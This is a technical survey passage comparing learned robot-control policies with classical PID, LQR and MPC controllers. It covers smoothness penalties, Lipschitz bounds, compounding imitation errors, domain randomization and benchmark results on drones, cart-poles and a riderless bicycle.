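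A switching controller does badly at holding still. At the target, λ is zero, so neither limit is right, and a controller that has only the two limits must keep alternating between them. Control theorists call this chattering. Suppose the pendulum's motor can deliver only +5 or −5, depending on the sign of 20x + 5x′, and the loop has a delay of 10 milliseconds. The torque then reverses about every 20 milliseconds, and the rod's tilt changes by less than 0.001 rad. The rod looks still, and a reward that depends only on its angle would be nearly perfect, but the motor buzzes and heats up, and its gears wear.

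### Steady-state error

Most feedforward policies also handle constant loads poorly, because they have no memory beyond the current observation and therefore no integral term. On the pendulum with a constant push w, a policy π can hold the rod at rest only where 9.81 sin x + w + π(x, 0) = 0. The rod can therefore rest upright only if π(0, 0) = −w, which a fixed function can satisfy for only one value of w. Training with random loads does not help if the policy has no information about which load is present.

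Even without a load, a network's output at the target isn't guaranteed to be exactly right. If the pendulum policy outputs 0.2 at upright instead of zero, the rod leans by 0.02 rad. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found a similar steady-state error in simulated drones. Their learned policy recovered from disturbances better than a carefully tuned controller based on PD loops, but settled less accurately. The reward contributes to this error. Theirs included a term exp(−error/δ), and with δ at its initial 0.8 metres, a one-centimetre error lowers that term by only about 1%. They reduced δ to 0.1 metres during training, so that the same error lowers the term by about 10%, and describe the change as key to avoiding a large steady-state error.

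Some policies have a partial memory because their observation includes their own previous action. A network could use it to integrate the error by adding a small correction to the previous action at every step, but only if the gain from the previous action to the new one is exactly one. If the gain is 0.99, the accumulated correction loses 1% of its value at every step. In a 50 Hz loop with ki = 10 alongside the standard PD terms, this loss leaves the robot leaning about 0.033 rad under the hanging weight, a third of the original lean.

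Recurrent networks have memory, but Félix-Arredondo and colleagues prove that the usual kind cannot reproduce an integral over all time. Every number in a standard LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of the output weights and bias. Under a constant error, the output of a PID controller with an integral term grows without limit, so the LSTM eventually cannot match it. The LSTM can still learn to integrate over the length of its training episodes. The limit also matters less in a loop that settles, because the integral stops growing once it cancels the load. However, the network lacks the PID controller's guarantee that the error is zero if the loop settles. A designer can restore this guarantee by leaving the integral to a PID controller and having the network add a correction.

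### Penalties on rough commands

Filtering can smooth a jittery command, but it also delays the signal, and a policy with high local gain tolerates little delay. When Mysore and colleagues put filters after a trained network on their simple task, two kinds caused overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The same filters had worked with a PID controller.

Their alternative, called CAPS, changes the training. It adds two penalties to the objective:

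- The temporal penalty is the difference between the policy's actions in one state and in the next.
- The spatial penalty is the difference between its actions in a state and in a randomly chosen state nearby.

Both penalties reduce the local gain, the first along the robot's actual motion and the second in all directions. Mysore and colleagues flew the resulting policies on a real drone, where the controller had to follow a pilot's commanded rotation rates. They compared these policies with a PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier network trained with an elaborate reward meant to produce smooth commands.

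| Controller | Mean error (deg/s) | Current (A) | Roughness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Roughness here is an average of the frequencies in the motor signal, weighted by their strength. Neuroflight followed the pilot's commands about as well as the PID controller but drew almost three times the current. CAPS drew the least current of the controllers that flew with an error below 10 deg/s, but its error was nearly twice the PID controller's. The PID controller was not a strong baseline, because its gains came from the Ziegler–Nichols rule.

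Later methods try to smooth the policy with less loss of performance. Ahn and colleagues keep only the temporal penalty and increase it gradually, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to act smoothly. They also prove that this penalty does some smoothing between states that are not consecutive. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. The average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the penalty. On a simulated pendulum trained with a standard algorithm, SAC, their method cut roughness from 0.98 to 0.29 and left the score unchanged at −149. CAPS reached 0.38 but lowered the score to −177. On a four-legged robot trained with PPO, their method cut roughness from 1.46 to 0.13 and doubled the score.

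An average can hide very high gain at a few inputs, though. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) attribute the weak results of an earlier method, L2C2, partly to averaging its penalty over all samples. As a result, training kept smoothing the policy in states where it was already smooth and neglected the few states with very high gain. Their version gives the worst samples more weight. On a real four-legged robot, it produced a smoother, more energy-efficient walk that also handled sudden changes in the commanded speed better.

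### Lipschitz-constrained policies

A stricter approach is to cap the local gain. A policy π has Lipschitz constant L if

‖π(a) − π(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

for every pair of observations a and b, with L the smallest number for which this is true. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large networks, so designers work with estimates or upper bounds.

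One common method penalises the gradient of the log-probability that the policy assigns to its actions. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid controller, adds this penalty to PPO. If the policy samples its actions from a normal distribution centred on the network's output with fixed standard deviation σ, the average penalty for a single action equals the squared local gain divided by σ². Training therefore lowers the gain in the states it samples. The penalty does not limit the gain in states the robot never visited, even though the method is called a "Lipschitz-constrained policy".

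Spectral normalization sets an upper limit on a network's feedback gain. A layer's weight matrix can stretch its input by at most its largest singular value, and ReLU units never stretch it further. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value makes this product one, and the designer can then choose the limit with a final scaling coefficient. The bound holds for every input, but it can be far above the true constant because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

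Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested both the gradient penalty and spectral normalization on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid. The policies commanded joint torques directly, 250 times a second. In simulation, the policy without any smoothing had a slightly lower velocity error than either Lipschitz method, but its torque changed more between steps, by an average of 27.4, compared with 9.8 for the gradient penalty and 9.3 for spectral normalization. On the real robot, the policy without smoothing vibrated and failed to walk in all three tests, although training had included sensor noise and delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The policies trained with the Lipschitz methods walked without visible vibration.

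The policy with spectral normalization followed commands less accurately than the one with the gradient penalty, with a squared velocity error of 0.032 against 0.016 when walking forwards. The limit was also hard to choose. A coefficient of 0.2 worked best, while 1.0 left the motion jittery and the policy failed to learn at 0.1. Shin and colleagues add that smoothness in simulation did not reliably predict which policies would vibrate on the hardware.

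Simpler penalties can work as well as a Lipschitz constraint, or better. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko et al., 2026) compared several methods on a simulated Unitree G1, using a baseline that already had a mild penalty on changes in the action. A Lipschitz-constrained policy reduced the rate of change of the leg commands from 12.0 to 8.8 rad/s, but its score for following velocity commands fell from 39.0 to 30.7. A stronger reward penalty, which also counted changes in the rate of change, reduced the rate to 5.9 rad/s, and the score fell only to 36.0.

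Panchal and colleagues' own method sets explicit limits on joint velocity, acceleration and torque, and ends training episodes at random when the robot approaches or exceeds them. It reached 5.0 rad/s with a score of 35.0. The limits are tighter for the arms than for the legs. Legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while arms carrying something should stay steady, and a single Lipschitz constant cannot make this distinction. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) likewise notes that earlier humanoid work typically used one bound for all directions.

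### What a Lipschitz bound proves

A Lipschitz bound limits how far an error in the observation can move the command. The standard PD controller has a Lipschitz constant of about 20.6, the length of its gain vector (20, 5), so an error of 0.01 rad in the angle can shift its command by at most about 0.21. A proven bound on a network limits the shift in its command in the same way, even for observations far outside the training data.

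A policy can satisfy a Lipschitz bound and still let the robot fall. A policy that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the rod falls. The bound restricts the size of the gain but not its sign, so the policy u = 20x + 5x′ has the same constant as the standard PD controller and drives the rod away from upright. An unstable plant needs a minimum gain as well as a maximum, so a bound that is too tight can make the task impossible. On the pendulum, no memoryless policy with a constant below 9.81 can balance the rod, because the policy's restoring push grows more slowly with the tilt than gravity does.

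If a plant is stable by itself, a low enough bound on the feedback gain can be enough to guarantee stability. For example, a pendulum hanging downwards with some friction returns to rest under any feedback that is weak enough, whatever its sign. The general result is called the small-gain theorem. It does not apply to a standing robot, which is unstable without feedback, so a proof of stability there needs the direction of the policy's response and a model of the plant as well as a limit on the gain.

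## How small errors grow once the loop is closed

A wrong response at some tilt does no harm until the robot reaches that tilt, and the policy's own commands help determine whether it does. A controller's mistake moves the robot and so changes the next observation, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes how this happens with a learned steering controller. Each small steering error shifts the car a little, and the shifts add up until the car is in positions that the training data hardly cover, where the network may make larger errors. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this change in the states a policy encounters.

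### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that distribution shift can make the cost of imitation errors grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, the expert's steps cost nothing, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is in states the expert visits. In the worst case, the first wrong action takes the robot to a state missing from the recordings, and every step from then on costs 1. If the task has T steps, a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

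ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If mistakes had no effect on later states, the expected number of lost steps would be only εT. For a policy that runs 50 times a second and errs once in 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5 lost steps in a 10-second task and 50 in a 20-second task. A policy that always recovers within a few steps does much better, because each mistake then adds a fixed number of lost steps.

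Counting wrong actions makes sense for chess moves but not for torques, because a network almost never outputs exactly the expert's torque. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that a learner can estimate a function from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. Counting wrong actions would then give an ε of 1, which makes the bound useless.

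For continuous commands, what matters is the size of the error and how much the closed loop amplifies it. Let e_t be the gap at step t between the robot's state and the state the expert would have reached. Then

e_(t+1) ≤ L e_t + δ

where δ is the most that the policy's error on the expert's own states can move the robot in one step, and L is the largest factor by which the loop can stretch an existing gap in one step. If L is below one, a gap that starts at zero never exceeds δ/(1 − L). If L is exactly one, the gap can grow in proportion to time, so its total over the task grows quadratically. Above one, the growth can be exponential. *SegDiff* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, builds on an analysis of this kind.

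A policy can match the expert perfectly on the expert's own states and still have an L above one. A more skilled expert makes fewer mistakes, so its recordings show less about how to recover from them. Suppose every recording shows the PD controller holding the pendulum exactly upright. The angle, velocity and command are always zero, so a network that always outputs zero reproduces the recordings perfectly. But with that network in control, a rod that starts 0.001 rad off vertical leans about 0.26 rad two seconds later.

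### Exponential growth on stable plants

It is no surprise that errors grow exponentially on a plant that falls over by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can also do so on a plant that comes to rest by itself. Their conditions look favourable to the learner:

- The gap between any two motions under the same commands shrinks exponentially, both with the expert in control and without it.
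- The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the recordings contain no noise.

The learner, however, is not given the plant's equations and cannot try out its policy. It must also return a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, apart from random noise that has the same distribution in every state.

In some tasks of this kind, n recordings are enough to reduce the error on the expert's states to a small ε_n, but the error in execution after H steps is at least of order 1.05^H ε_n, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H, and no learning algorithm can avoid it using the expert's recordings alone.

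The proof centers on two plants that look identical in the recordings. Each has two state variables, and in part of the recordings the first stays at zero while the second moves. Copying the expert determines how the policy responds to the second variable but leaves the strength of its response to the first, a, unknown. In one version of the example, each step multiplies a small error in the first variable by 1.5 + a on one plant and by a − 0.875 on the other. The error shrinks on the first plant only if a is below −0.5, and on the second only if a is above −0.125. No value of a meets both conditions, so at least one plant amplifies the error whatever value the learner chooses.

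Sending no commands would leave both plants stable, but it would not copy the expert. The first plant is stable by itself only because its two variables influence each other, and the copied response cancels part of that influence. In simulations of a plant built on this example, ordinary imitation performed worse when run as its error on held-out recordings fell, and random commands did better than any learned policy.

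Simchowitz and colleagues designed these plants to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often real tasks behave this way. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) provides some evidence by following action errors from individual states in imitation-learning systems. It found few states where the errors clearly shrank, and growth was common among the states where the measurement was conclusive.

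### Remedies for imitation learning

A designer who knows the plant's equations can restrict the search to policies that stabilize it. If the equations are unknown but the plant is stable by itself, the policy can instead respond to errors less often, as in action chunking. The network reads the state, outputs a sequence of commands, and reads the state again only after the robot has carried out several of them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep the squared error of the whole motion within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task. During each chunk, the plant's own stability shrinks the error. The proof assumes that the predicted commands would also be stable on some model of the plant, a condition that ordinary training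 does not enforce.

A low-level PD loop can supply the stability that chunking needs. Suppose a pendulum policy sends the standard PD loop half a second of angle targets at a time. For small tilts, the angle gap between two motions following the same targets shrinks to 46% of its initial size by the end of the chunk. If the policy sends torques instead, the gap grows by a factor of 2.5. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in simulation. Slightly longer chunks greatly improved success on a tool-hanging task in which a low-level controller tracked the hand's position. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a loop.

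For unstable plants, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands in some demonstrations. The robot executes the noisy command, but they record the clean one. On the pendulum, the noise tilts the rod, so the recordings contain the PD controller's response and a network can learn the slope of −20. The noise enters through the motor, as the policy's errors will, so it pushes the robot in the same directions as those errors would.

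If half the demonstrations are noisy, the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the task's length, provided the plant and the policies are smooth. On simulated running robots, training on this mix worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly. Recording the noisy commands instead of the clean ones ruined performance.

DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is the best-known method that consults the expert. The learned policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the correct command for each state the robot reaches, and the policy is retrained with these examples added. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls it a standard method. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, on an unstable model of a plasma, training on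 the learner's own states reduces the growth of error from exponential to polynomial. On a robot, the drawback is that a partly trained policy has to run the machine while the expert labels its mistakes.

### Lyapunov exponents of learned policies

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the policy trains on states that its own actions produce. Even so, the resulting loop can amplify small differences. A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast:

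λ = lim (1/t) ln(‖δ_t‖ / ‖δ_0‖)

Here δ_0 is a tiny difference between two starting states, δ_t is the difference after time t, and the limit is taken as t goes to infinity. The two motions converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. A system has one exponent for each state variable, and the largest usually determines what happens to a small error. Near upright, both of the pendulum's exponents are −2.5 per second with the standard PD controller. With the motor off and no friction, they are +3.1 and −3.1 per second.

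Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for policies trained with three then-standard algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). They started simulated robots 0.0001 apart and followed them for 1,000 steps, regularly resetting the separation to a small size so that they kept measuring local growth. On the simple tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging it up), the motions converged under SAC and TD3. On four harder tasks, with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, the motions diverged exponentially under all three algorithms. The exponents were about zero when no controller acted, so the policies caused the divergence.

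Two walkers that start 0.0001 apart may soon put their feet down at different times, yet both can keep walking without falling over. Even a perfectly regular gait has a largest Lyapunov exponent of zero, because a walker that starts a moment ahead stays a moment ahead. In chaotic motion, neighbouring paths separate exponentially but remain in a bounded region. Dreamer V3's cart-pole was mildly chaotic and still scored 979 out of 1,000, because the pole kept moving within a small region near upright.

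Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of its exponents is negative, but these signs don't prove that the motion is bounded. In the upright position, a pendulum with the motor off and friction of −x′ has exponents of +2.7 and −3.7, which add up to −1, but it simply falls. An engineer needs separate evidence of boundedness, such as the high average rewards of these policies.

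Chaos can also reduce performance. When Young and Pugeault changed the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, the motions separated noticeably after about 50 steps and the total reward varied significantly. A successful test from one starting state is therefore weak evidence that the controller will succeed from another very close to it.

Dreamer V3 learns a model of the plant and trains its policy on predicted motions. A version modified to reduce the divergence predicts three possible futures from each starting state and penalises the policy for the variance between them. The penalty usually lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent, but the exponent remained positive in six of the seven tasks.

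| Task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

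With an exponent of 0.169 per step, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 55 steps if the growth never levelled off. At 0.065, it would take about 140 steps. The modified policies also handled sensor noise better in four of the six tasks and about equally well in the other two.

### Simulator mismatch

These measurements compare motions inside one simulator. A real robot also differs from its simulator, and training rewards a policy for exploiting anything in the simulator, including its errors. Suppose the simulated pendulum's hinge has friction of −x′ and the reward penalises motor effort. A policy could learn u = −20x, which adds no damping, because the simulated friction brings the rod to rest.

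Suppose the real hinge has only a fifth of that friction and the command arrives 20 milliseconds late. The late command is based on where the rod was 20 milliseconds earlier, and this delay acts like negative damping of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. This exceeds the real friction of 0.2, so the rod's swing doubles about every seven seconds. Neither error makes much difference to the standard PD controller, whose own damping is 5.

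*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) reports a successful and a failed transfer on the same laboratory cart-pole. Xu and Tran trained one policy to balance the pole, using an accurate model without random variation. The policy worked on the hardware without further training and recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees.

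A second policy, trained to swing the pole up, succeeded in simulation but wrecked the cart in about two seconds. At one point it switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and its plastic wheels broke. When Xu and Tran added moderate noise to the simulation, the same violent switching appeared there. They suspect the policy failed because the training did not account for the motor's physical limits or small errors in the model.

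Their first remedy was a low-pass filter that smoothed the voltage with a time constant of 0.3 seconds. They included the filter in the training simulation as well as on the hardware, so the policy could learn to compensate for its lag. Adding a filter only after training, as Mysore and colleagues did in their simple task, can destabilize the loop.

### Domain randomization

Their second remedy was domain randomization, the usual one in robot learning. The designer chooses which simulator properties to treat as uncertain and sets a range for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges and usually keeps them until the episode ends. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws.

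Suppose the pendulum's delay varies between 0 and 40 milliseconds. A policy with ten times the standard gains becomes unstable at about 30 milliseconds, so it fails in roughly a quarter of the episodes. Training therefore tends to produce lower gains.

The method assumes that the real robot resembles one of the simulated ones. Varying the simulated mass does not protect against a delay that the simulator leaves out. The average reward can also hide failures within the simulated range. If the motor's strength varies between 0.4 and 1.6 times its assumed value, the standard PD controller drops the rod whenever the strength is below 0.49, which happens in about 7.5% of the draws. Raising kp to 25 would prevent these falls, but if the reward penalises motor effort, a kp of 20 may still give a higher average reward.

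Widening the ranges also has a drawback. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025) note in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* that domain randomization gives up some performance for robustness and produces conservative policies. A policy without memory has to respond to a weak motor and a strong one in the same way. Some designers therefore add a network that infers the current conditions from the robot's sensors.

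Xu and Tran's results show how much the choice of ranges can matter. They trained several swing-up policies with the filter and tested each 100 times in simulation under strong noise, then on the real cart-pole. In the results below, policies trained with randomization used ranges that started at zero and widened during training.

| Randomized properties | Simulated swing-ups that succeeded | Real cart-pole |
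|---|---|---|
| None | 82 and 83 (two policies) | Failed |
| Three motor properties, ±5% | 100 | Succeeded |
| Those three and hinge friction, ±10% | 88 | Failed |
| All physical properties, ±10% | 88 | Failed |

When four properties varied over the full ±10% range from the first episode, the policy never swung the pole up, even in simulation without noise. Xu and Tran changed the number of properties, the size of the ranges and the speed of widening together, so the table doesn't show which change was responsible for the difference in results. They describe the evidence as limited. Still, all the policies in the table completed most of their simulated swing-ups, but only one worked on the hardware.

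Randomization can also make the worst cases less severe. In *End-to-end QP-based policies*, Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated lunar lander whose remaining fuel sloshes like a pendulum. The controller planned ahead by solving an optimization problem at each step, rather than using an ordinary neural network. The problem included no model of the slosh, and training adjusted the problem's weights. Vega and colleagues tuned one version with a single slosh model and another with random slosh masses, lengths and damping. Over 1,000 simulated landers, the second version's largest landing error was less than a third of the first's.

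A designer can also give bad cases more weight during training. If J_i is the cost on simulated plant i, Vega and colleagues' objective is

(1/β) ln( average of exp(βJ_i) )

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst cost in the sample. Suppose 999 plants have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 100. The average is about 1.1 and the worst case is 100. Setting β = 0.1 gives about 31, so the one bad plant affects training much more than it would under the average.

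Policies trained with randomization have a strong record on hardware, especially in legged robots, but nobody has derived a useful worst-case bound from the method. Xu and Tran know of no bound on the loss of performance between simulator and robot that covers continuous commands, since the known results require a finite set of actions. Designers can also train a policy on failures found by an adversary, such as the falls that Shi and colleagues provoked in ANYmal, but the policy then learns only from the failures that the search found.

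### Training against a worst-case disturbance

Control engineers had a worst-case method long before domain randomization. H-infinity control limits how much any disturbance can disturb the output, relative to the disturbance's own size. If w is the disturbance and y is a signal the designer wants to keep small, the H-infinity norm is

‖T‖∞ = sup ‖y‖ / ‖w‖

where each size is the square root of the signal's summed squares over time, and sup means the largest value over all disturbances of finite size. For a linear loop, this equals the largest amplification of any sine wave.

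With the standard gains, the pendulum's norm from push to tilt is 0.098 rad per unit of push. The worst disturbance is a constant push, which causes the same lean as the hanging weight did. If kd is only 1, a constant push still causes a lean of 0.098 rad, but a push that reverses in time with the rod's own swing, completing a full cycle about every two seconds, produces swings of 0.32 rad. Training with random constant loads would hardly reveal this weakness, but an adversary that could choose its pushes would search for it.

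The requirement that the norm stay below some level η can be written as a game. The total

J = Σ (y² − η²w²)

must not exceed zero for any disturbance. The controller chooses commands to make J small, and an adversary chooses disturbances to make it large. The term −η²w² charges the adversary for its effort, so it gains only if a push does more damage than it costs. For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers can solve the game through a matrix equation. For nonlinear plants, the equation is usually too hard to solve directly.

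Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, approximate the solution with two neural networks, one for each player. Training repeats four steps:

1. Both networks act on the simulated plant, with some random variation.
2. Further networks learn to predict the total cost from the state, the command and the disturbance.
3. The controller's weights move in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, and the adversary's weights in the direction that raises it.
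4. If the estimated J is positive, η rises; if it is negative, η falls.

Lee and Lee tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow three flight paths in random wind. In the strongest wind, up to 20 m/s, its mean position error was about 0.22 metres, compared with about 0.36 for DDPG, the best of four ordinary algorithms. In wind of up to 5 m/s, DDPG was more accurate, at about 0.12 metres compared with 0.17 for the new method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Lee and Lee trained the ordinary algorithms with wind of at most 5 m/s. In their experience, stronger disturbances prevented those algorithms from learning a reasonable policy.

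They also estimated the ratio of each controller's cost to the size of the disturbance. Their method had the lowest ratio in most tests, but on one path in the strongest wind its ratio was 140, compared with 77 for DDPG. These figures are averages over random winds, whereas the H-infinity norm is the ratio for the worst disturbance, which random winds may never include.

Training against an adversary also depends on the adversary being able to produce the disturbances that matter. Lee and Lee's adversary applies forces to the quadrotor but cannot bias a sensor or delay a command. Even for forces, training may stop before the adversary has found the worst one. The game is also equivalent to the H-infinity requirement only under special conditions such as linearity. Vega and colleagues point out that a classical H-infinity design for a linear plant with uncertain properties minimises a certified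 upper bound on the amplification, while their learned version minimises the largest amplification in a sample. The amplification can be larger for a plant or disturbance outside the sample.

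## Measured comparisons of learned and classical controllers

Training against random or adversarial disturbances produces no certified bound, so the evidence for replacing a classical controller with a learned policy comes from experiments that run both on the same plant. Most of these experiments measure average performance, as a mean error or a success rate, on a plant that behaves as it did during training. To measure brittleness, an experiment must change a condition, such as motor lag or the size of a push, beyond what the controllers were prepared for and record how much worse each one performs.

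These experiments often use a classical controller other than PID. Some researchers use LQR, which minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and commands. Others, especially those working on legged robots, use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, MPC uses a model of the plant to plan the best commands for a short time ahead, carries out the first and plans again. A policy that beats MPC may not beat PID, because MPC, unlike PID, relies on a model of the plant to choose its commands.

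### Three unfair advantages

By 2025 many researchers accepted that learned policies fly drones more accurately than classical controllers. Kunapuli and colleagues went through the earlier comparisons and found that the policy often had up to three advantages:

- Training optimised the policy for the score used in the comparison, while an engineer tuned the classical controller by hand until it flew well enough.
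- The policy trained on the same kind of flight as the test, while the classical gains came from hovering.
- The policy could see upcoming points of the path, while the classical controller made little or no use of them.

The third advantage matters because a PD loop reacts to an error only after it appears. Suppose the pendulum's setpoint r oscillates by ±0.1 rad at 3 rad/s, and the standard loop uses u = 20(r − x) + 5(r′ − x′). The angle is wrong by up to 0.125 rad, more than the commanded swing. Adding a feedforward term, r″ − 9.81 sin r, to the command supplies the torque that the planned motion needs, and the error shrinks to zero as it does with a fixed setpoint.

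Kunapuli and colleagues built their classical controller from two PD loops with feedforward. The position loop converts the drone's position and velocity errors into a desired acceleration. A drone can push only along the axis of its propellers, so it must tilt to accelerate in the desired direction, and the attitude loop controls this tilt. An automatic search chose the controller's eight gains using the same reward and flights that trained the policy. The policy and the second network used in its training have 275,717 weights in total.

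They then removed the improvements from the classical controller one at a time. A simulated drone had to move the tip of its rigid arm along a curving path. Each figure is an average over 1,000 flights.

| Classical controller | Position error (m) |
|---|---|
| Tuned automatically on this task, with feedforward | 0.136 |
| Tuned automatically for hovering, with feedforward | 0.153 |
| Tuned by hand on this task, with feedforward | 0.167 |
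| Tuned automatically on this task, no feedforward | 0.318 |
| Tuned automatically on this task, integral term instead of feedforward | 0.350 |

The learned policy's error was 0.117 metres, about a third of the error of the classical controller with an integral term, but only 14% lower than that of the best classical version, which also used upcoming points on the path. Most of the policy's apparent advantage therefore came from knowing where the path was going. Without the upcoming points, its error rose to 0.406 metres. An integral term is a poor substitute for this information because the command the drone needs keeps changing along a curving path.

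### Average performance with equal tuning

On a drone without the arm, the policy's position error was 0.119 metres and the cascaded PD controller's was 0.158. The drones started up to half a metre off the path in each direction. The policy closed this gap faster but settled less accurately, so it has an advantage in a short test but loses it to PD in a long one. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the PD controller did better on the reward, but their figures support this only for the drone with the arm, where PD scored 13.8 out of 15 and the policy 13.6. Without the arm, the policy scored 14.2 and PD 13.4.

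The faster response matters most when time is short. In a simulated ball-catching task, the policy caught 65% of balls and the PD controller caught 30% when they had 0.79 seconds to reach the ball. When they had about two seconds, the policy caught 99% and the PD controller caught 97%.

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) reports a similarly close result for an underwater robot. Its strongest classical controller used feedback linearization, which uses a model to cancel the nonlinear forces on the robot and then applies a linear control law. In simulation, this controller followed a pipeline with an error of 0.146 metres, compared with 0.142 metres for a policy trained with PPO and 0.231 metres for one trained with TRPO, a related algorithm. All three completed every run. The classical controller needed no training, but it had the simulator's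 exact equations, which no engineer has for a real robot.

A few years earlier, learned controllers had already produced mixed results on industrial plants. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for nine simulated systems with several reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the best one for each. The classical baselines were the controllers that came with the simulations: MPC in five systems, PID in two, PID with a lookup table in one, and PI with feedforward in one. On the two systems with plain PID, a steam condenser and a water tank, the learned controllers did better on every measure, largely because the PID controllers sometimes overshot briefly. On a wind turbine, which must stay within limits on torque, blade angle and rotor speed at the same time, the learned controllers repeatedly broke the hard safety limits, and the average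 errors barely reflected this.

That benchmark used PID controllers that had not been retuned for its scores, so the comparison contains the first of the unfair advantages that Kunapuli and colleagues describe. The benchmark paper's remedy was to combine learned and classical controllers. It tested three ways of doing this, and switching between the two according to the situation worked best on most systems.

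### A riderless bicycle

The largest reported improvement over PID is in balancing a bicycle, which has to steer to stay up. In *CycleRL*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 simulated episodes and counted those in which the bicycle never leaned more than 0.5 rad. PID succeeded in 76.50% of them, LQR in 93.24%, a more advanced linear law in 96.43% and the learned policy in 99.90%. The longest continuous ride was over half an hour with the learned policy and 15 seconds with PID.

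However, the classical controllers were tested at 2.0 m/s and the policy at 2 to 3 m/s, where steering has a stronger effect on the lean. The policy's 99.49% success rate in a separate test at 1 to 3 m/s partly resolves this concern. The PID result is harder to interpret because PID succeeded in far fewer than 95% of episodes at 2.0 m/s, yet Liu and colleagues give 1.84 m/s as its minimum sustaining speed, which they define as the lowest speed with at least 95% success. The test conditions presumably differed.

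The PID gains also came from the Ziegler–Nichols rule, which tends to produce loops with little robustness. *Control of a Twin Rotor using Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) used the same rule to tune its PID baseline in a simulation of a laboratory machine that resembles a helicopter. In calm air, the PID controller settled faster than the learned one but overshot more. In simulated wind, it oscillated more and did not settle. A PID loop tuned for a larger stability margin might have performed better, so the experiment does not show whether the weakness lies in PID control or in the tuning rule.

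Liu and colleagues also tested their policy in harder conditions, but without the baselines, so the results don't show whether PID or LQR would have done worse. The policy's success rate fell to 96.38% with severe sensor noise, 90.84% when a tenth of the sensor data went missing, 86.21% at 3 to 5 m/s and 76.60% over gentle steps. The high-speed drop occurred even though training had included commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s. Liu and colleagues attribute it to sharp turns at speed, where small steering errors have large effects and the motor's lag matters more.

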